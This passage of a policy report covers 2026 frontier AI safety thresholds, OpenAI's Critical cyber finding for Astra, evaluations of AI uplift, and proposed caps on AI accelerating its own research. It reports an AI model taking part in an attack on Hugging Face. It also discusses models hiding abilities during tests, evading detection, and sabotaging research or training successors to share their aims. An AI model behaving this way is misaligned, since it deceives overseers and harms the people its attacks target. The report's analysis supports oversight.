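| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats; higher threshold: helps an expert create a new one, or makes a threat without human help | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets; higher threshold: attacks hardened systems by itself |
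| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale; lower threshold: significant but not severe harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe things a model can do, so a tester can look for an example of a model doing them. Google's threshold is about expected harm, which also depends on how many people would attack and how well others can defend against them. Two testers could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached Google's threshold.

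Each company also measures a model's help against a different baseline. For biology, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is access to nothing better than the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps standards from loosening over time. If companies compared each new model with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to add much.

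Google considers competitors' models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, Google thinks the added risk from releasing its own is likely to be low. A competitor's release of such a model can therefore make it easier for Google to justify its own release.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so no level of hacking skill calls for stronger safeguards under it. This does not mean that the company ignores cyber risk, because the policy covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, and the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

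### Trials with people and tests by governments

A model can answer virology questions better than most experts without being much use to a novice in a laboratory. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares people who get help from AI with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

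The AI group did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. A combined estimate put the AI group's success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices competent at the whole process. It was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and it doesn't show what Astra could do for similar people a year later.

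Governments also run their own tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute found that models completed about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. In 2025, the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

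A series like this lets a government follow progress without relying on developers' own scores, but the institute still depends on developers for early access. When the institute examined features of Astra that affect how well people can monitor it, it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cyber skill. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

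- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it.

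Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in software that runs code from web pages. The score was weaker evidence than it seemed. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

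Next, OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 agents to help it. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

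Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's first condition requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", but its expert tests covered only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether Astra would also succeed against other systems. Irregular's results give reason to doubt it, but Irregular ran its tests without internet access, and a longer attempt with more agents might have gone better. Since a wrong "no" could have led to weaker safeguards, OpenAI had good reason to lean towards "yes".

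OpenAI made these decisions itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group advised on the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided the safeguards were sufficient for release.

After the August announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. Separately, the company had paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

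OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and initially limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

The Critical finding delayed Astra and restricted its use, but did not keep it off the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet said how it would respond to Critical abilities. Outsiders could therefore check the August and September decisions against little more than OpenAI's general promise to reduce the risk sufficiently.

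### Objections and replies

Companies set their own thresholds and can change them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

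Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. In 2024, it stopped treating an early level of autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought that level dangerous enough. In May 2026, it reworded its threshold for new biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

Companies can reply that the first thresholds were guesses, and that keeping a bad one would be worse than correcting it. That is a good argument for allowing revisions, but not for letting the company that benefits from a weaker threshold make the final decision. Anthropic publishes a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see them. It also thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

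Tests also cover only the harms that somebody foresaw. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber skill as High, below Critical, yet the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that used tools. It has since required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this rule applies below the Critical level, it offers some protection even when the company has misjudged which abilities are dangerous.

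Test results arrive only after much of the training is complete. Companies partly deal with this by testing unfinished versions, as OpenAI did with Astra. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. If Google decides that a model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold. An early warning gives a company time to prepare before release, but by then a capable model already exists, and someone could steal it or it could cause harm during testing.

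OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a better setup or further training might bring out abilities the testers missed.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by hiding an ability. Testers can make tests more realistic, compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use and look for signs that the model is failing on purpose. None of these methods is fully reliable, so a low score from a model that can recognise tests is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from one that cannot.

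### Laws that leave the level to companies

Like California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to publish their safety frameworks, at least in summary. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both. The framework repeats SB 53's figures for deaths and damage, which describe the size of the harm, but OpenAI decides how capable a model must be to create such a risk and which test scores would indicate that capability.

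According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave the details open. OpenAI plans to retire several of its biology tests, so a statute that named them would already need revision. But leaving them open also lets two companies obey the same law while applying different safeguards to equally dangerous models.

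Some risks have no firm threshold at all:

- **Manipulation.** OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and lists no levels. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Google has one level, which it also calls exploratory.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.
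- **Loss of control.** OpenAI describes three levels, but considers them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's second level for loss of control includes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. The framework does not specify which tests, or how often a model would have to evade detection.

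## How much AI speeds up AI research

In 2026, a new headline metric came into use that measures how much faster AI research goes when AI does part of it. Forecasts based on training compute or past trends assume that research continues at roughly its usual pace. If models do more of the research, each one helps produce the next one sooner, so training compute and past trends may not predict the next step.

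Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of its research. The next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and however many follow, all of them would arrive within two years of the start. But the easiest improvements tend to come first. If each generation also requires twice as much research as the last, the interval stays at 12 months. Whether forecasts of runaway progress are right depends on which case is closer to the truth.

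*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging one. In November, an outside assessment of Anthropic's research added to the alarm. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, could arrive as soon as the following summer, depending on whom one asks.

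### Four measures that people confuse

| Measure | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | AI's lines as a share of all new lines | AI may write more code than the work requires |
| Time saved per task | Time for similar tasks with and without AI | It leaves out the rest of the job |
| Output per researcher | Experiments or projects finished per person | More experiments may not mean better ones |
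| Overall pace of progress | How fast the models improve | Extra compute and staff also affect it |

In an invented laboratory, a research project takes 100 days. Half of that time goes on writing code, and half on choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. AI then makes the coding ten times as fast, so it takes five days instead of 50. The project still takes 55 days, which is a speed-up of only 1.8. The general formula is:

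overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of work affected + share of work affected / speed-up on that work)

If coding takes 50 days of a 100-day project, speeding up coding alone can make the project at most twice as fast, because the other work still takes 50 days. If AI made 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole project would be 5.3 times as fast.

AI might write 95% of this laboratory's code, a more impressive headline figure than 1.8. Even 1.8 may overstate the gain in output per researcher. If the laboratory's chips can handle only 30% more experiments, they become the new limit, and progress rises even less if the extra experiments test weaker ideas. But 1.8 could also be too low, because the formula assumes that people keep working in the same way. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort may use it to plan experiments better and waste less time on bad ones.

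### The trial in which developers misjudged AI

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them on a task. In July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

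On average, the developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI than without it. Before the trial, they had expected AI to reduce their working time by an average of 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Random assignment kept the developers from saving AI for the tasks that suited it best. But the sample was small, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero effect. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The 19% figure is therefore weak evidence about other programmers or later models. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more in the long run, because companies still ask staff how much AI helps them.

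METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the following winter, found that newer models did seem to speed developers up materially. It also concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks when they expected AI to speed up the work. AI probably helped less on the remaining tasks, so the true speed-up was likely larger than the raw estimate.

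Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A developer might need 90 minutes for a task without AI, but two hours to supervise agents working on three such tasks. Each task takes a third longer, but all three would have taken four and a half hours without AI. A trial that timed each task separately would record a slowdown even though output per hour had more than doubled. METR has since explored other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

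### Figures from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a researcher's, output would quadruple. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to train larger systems. The company aims to have a human-supervised automated AI researcher by March 2028.

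In its November follow-up, OpenAI divided its measurements into three groups. Inputs include how much staff use agents and how this compares with the cost of human labour. Process covers research activity and researchers' own views. Outputs include lines of code changed, experiments run and scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Of these, only the index directly measures whether the models are improving faster; the amount of code changed and the number of experiments run can rise without that happening.

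METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, based on 11 weeks of work from August to October 2026. A small team examined internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding applies to well-defined tasks, and that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.8 times. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

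The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. As with the public indices, progress on messier work may have sped up less.

Outsiders cannot choose between these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where they relied on redacted material, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

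*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's assessment is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data they cannot see.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

A speed-up of two has a special meaning for Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it under two conditions:

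- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research plausibly explains the difference, rather than more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports that view, but the estimate of 1.4 does not. If AI was already speeding up research during METR's baseline period, which ran until October 2025, the comparison understates the total effect.

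Cotra also points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate covers the present pace but provides little evidence about whether each further improvement will be harder to find, so it can't confirm or rule out such a forecast.

### Proposals to limit the speed-up

California's November 2026 report recommends a cap on both the development and the use of recursive self-improvement. The Governor describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input".

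On 7 December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Every month, they would publish how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest.

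Accounts differ on when the limits would apply. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* says the office could impose them after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. If so, someone would have to measure the acceleration before the state could impose a cap. A separate bill from state senator Jerry McNerney would pause the development of recursive self-improvement.

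A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on capability growth or on the inputs to development. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the bill's biggest problem. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in three years at its earlier rate.

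The most detailed proposals come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who call them tentative. They suggest that the government start with the simplest option and move towards harder ones, choosing either the second or the third:

1. Temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, for example by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers.
2. Require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. This leaves at most 5% for everything else.
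3. Allow companies to use a model for AI research only some time after its training ends, perhaps nine months.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors judge whether each company stays below it.

The fourth option is closest to the real goal, and Lifland and colleagues think it would be ideal if regulators did it well. But assessments of the risk are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. A limit of 1% a month would also allow a risk of about 11% over a year.

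### What regulators would have to measure

The effect of a cap on AI self-improvement depends largely on how legislators define the term. OpenAI's current research would not count under the definition in the governor's announcement, because people still direct it. A cap based on that definition would restrict nothing until people had already stopped directing the research. But a law covering any use of AI to develop AI would apply to a programmer who asks a model to correct a spelling mistake in training software.

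How regulators classify compute could matter more than the size of the cap. Imagine a company that uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 35% for training and experiments, and 5% to run agents that write research code. Under a 10% cap, the company could carry on as before if only the agents count. If training and experiments count too, it would have to cut the combined 40% by three-quarters.

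Companies could also relabel capability research as safety research. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research but also made chatbots much more useful, so a company could honestly describe similar work as either. Under the second AI Futures proposal, the company would publish the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to classify the work, because a company that hid capability research there would be giving the results to its rivals and would gain little.

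Customer use has the same problem, and publication would not solve it. A laboratory could have an affiliate or contractor buy access to its models and do research on its behalf. It could also train its next model on answers produced for real customers, so the same computation would serve both the customers and the training. An auditor would need to know who receives the output and how it is used.

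Cloud companies' records of chip use do not show whether the chips were used to serve customers or to test a new training method, so evaluators would need access to a company's internal records. Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation under the California bill is still unclear. IFP, a think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and faster development of verification technology.

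A waiting period is simpler to check, because an auditor needs only the date when training ended and a record of which models did research. But a developer might keep training an old model and argue that the original date still applies. The law would have to specify how much further training restarts the waiting period.

Limits on shares of compute, unlike limits on amounts, also loosen as a company's total compute grows. If the total quadruples in a year, a 10% cap allows as much restricted work as a 40% cap would have a year earlier, and better algorithms would let the same compute accomplish more. California's quarterly reviews could correct for this only if the office knew each company's total compute as well as the shares.

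### The case for and against caps

A cap can take effect before a company releases a model, which matters because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased. More time between generations would let researchers study one model before it helps build the next. Lifland and colleagues add that a waiting period would delay when AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

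OpenAI argues that automated research could also help make AI safe and build defences against dangerous systems. A cap on all AI-assisted research would slow that work too, although reserving a share for safety research would protect some of it. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is another reason for caution, because a strict cap would be excessive if the true speed-up is 1.1, and a mild one might achieve little if it is 2.9. This uncertainty is a better argument against a fixed cap than against monthly reports, which would give regulators evidence that companies now choose whether to share.

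Opponents can also object that American limits would help China catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable research to steal. That is convincing to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, but improvements that Chinese companies find themselves would still narrow the gap.

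Measuring the speed-up draws attention to feedback inside laboratories that public benchmarks can miss until a company releases the resulting models. It doesn't capture harm from models already in use. If every laboratory stopped improving its models, criminals could still use existing ones for the frauds that Puri studied. A rule that 70% of compute must serve customers could even make today's models cheaper and more widely available, including to people who misuse them.
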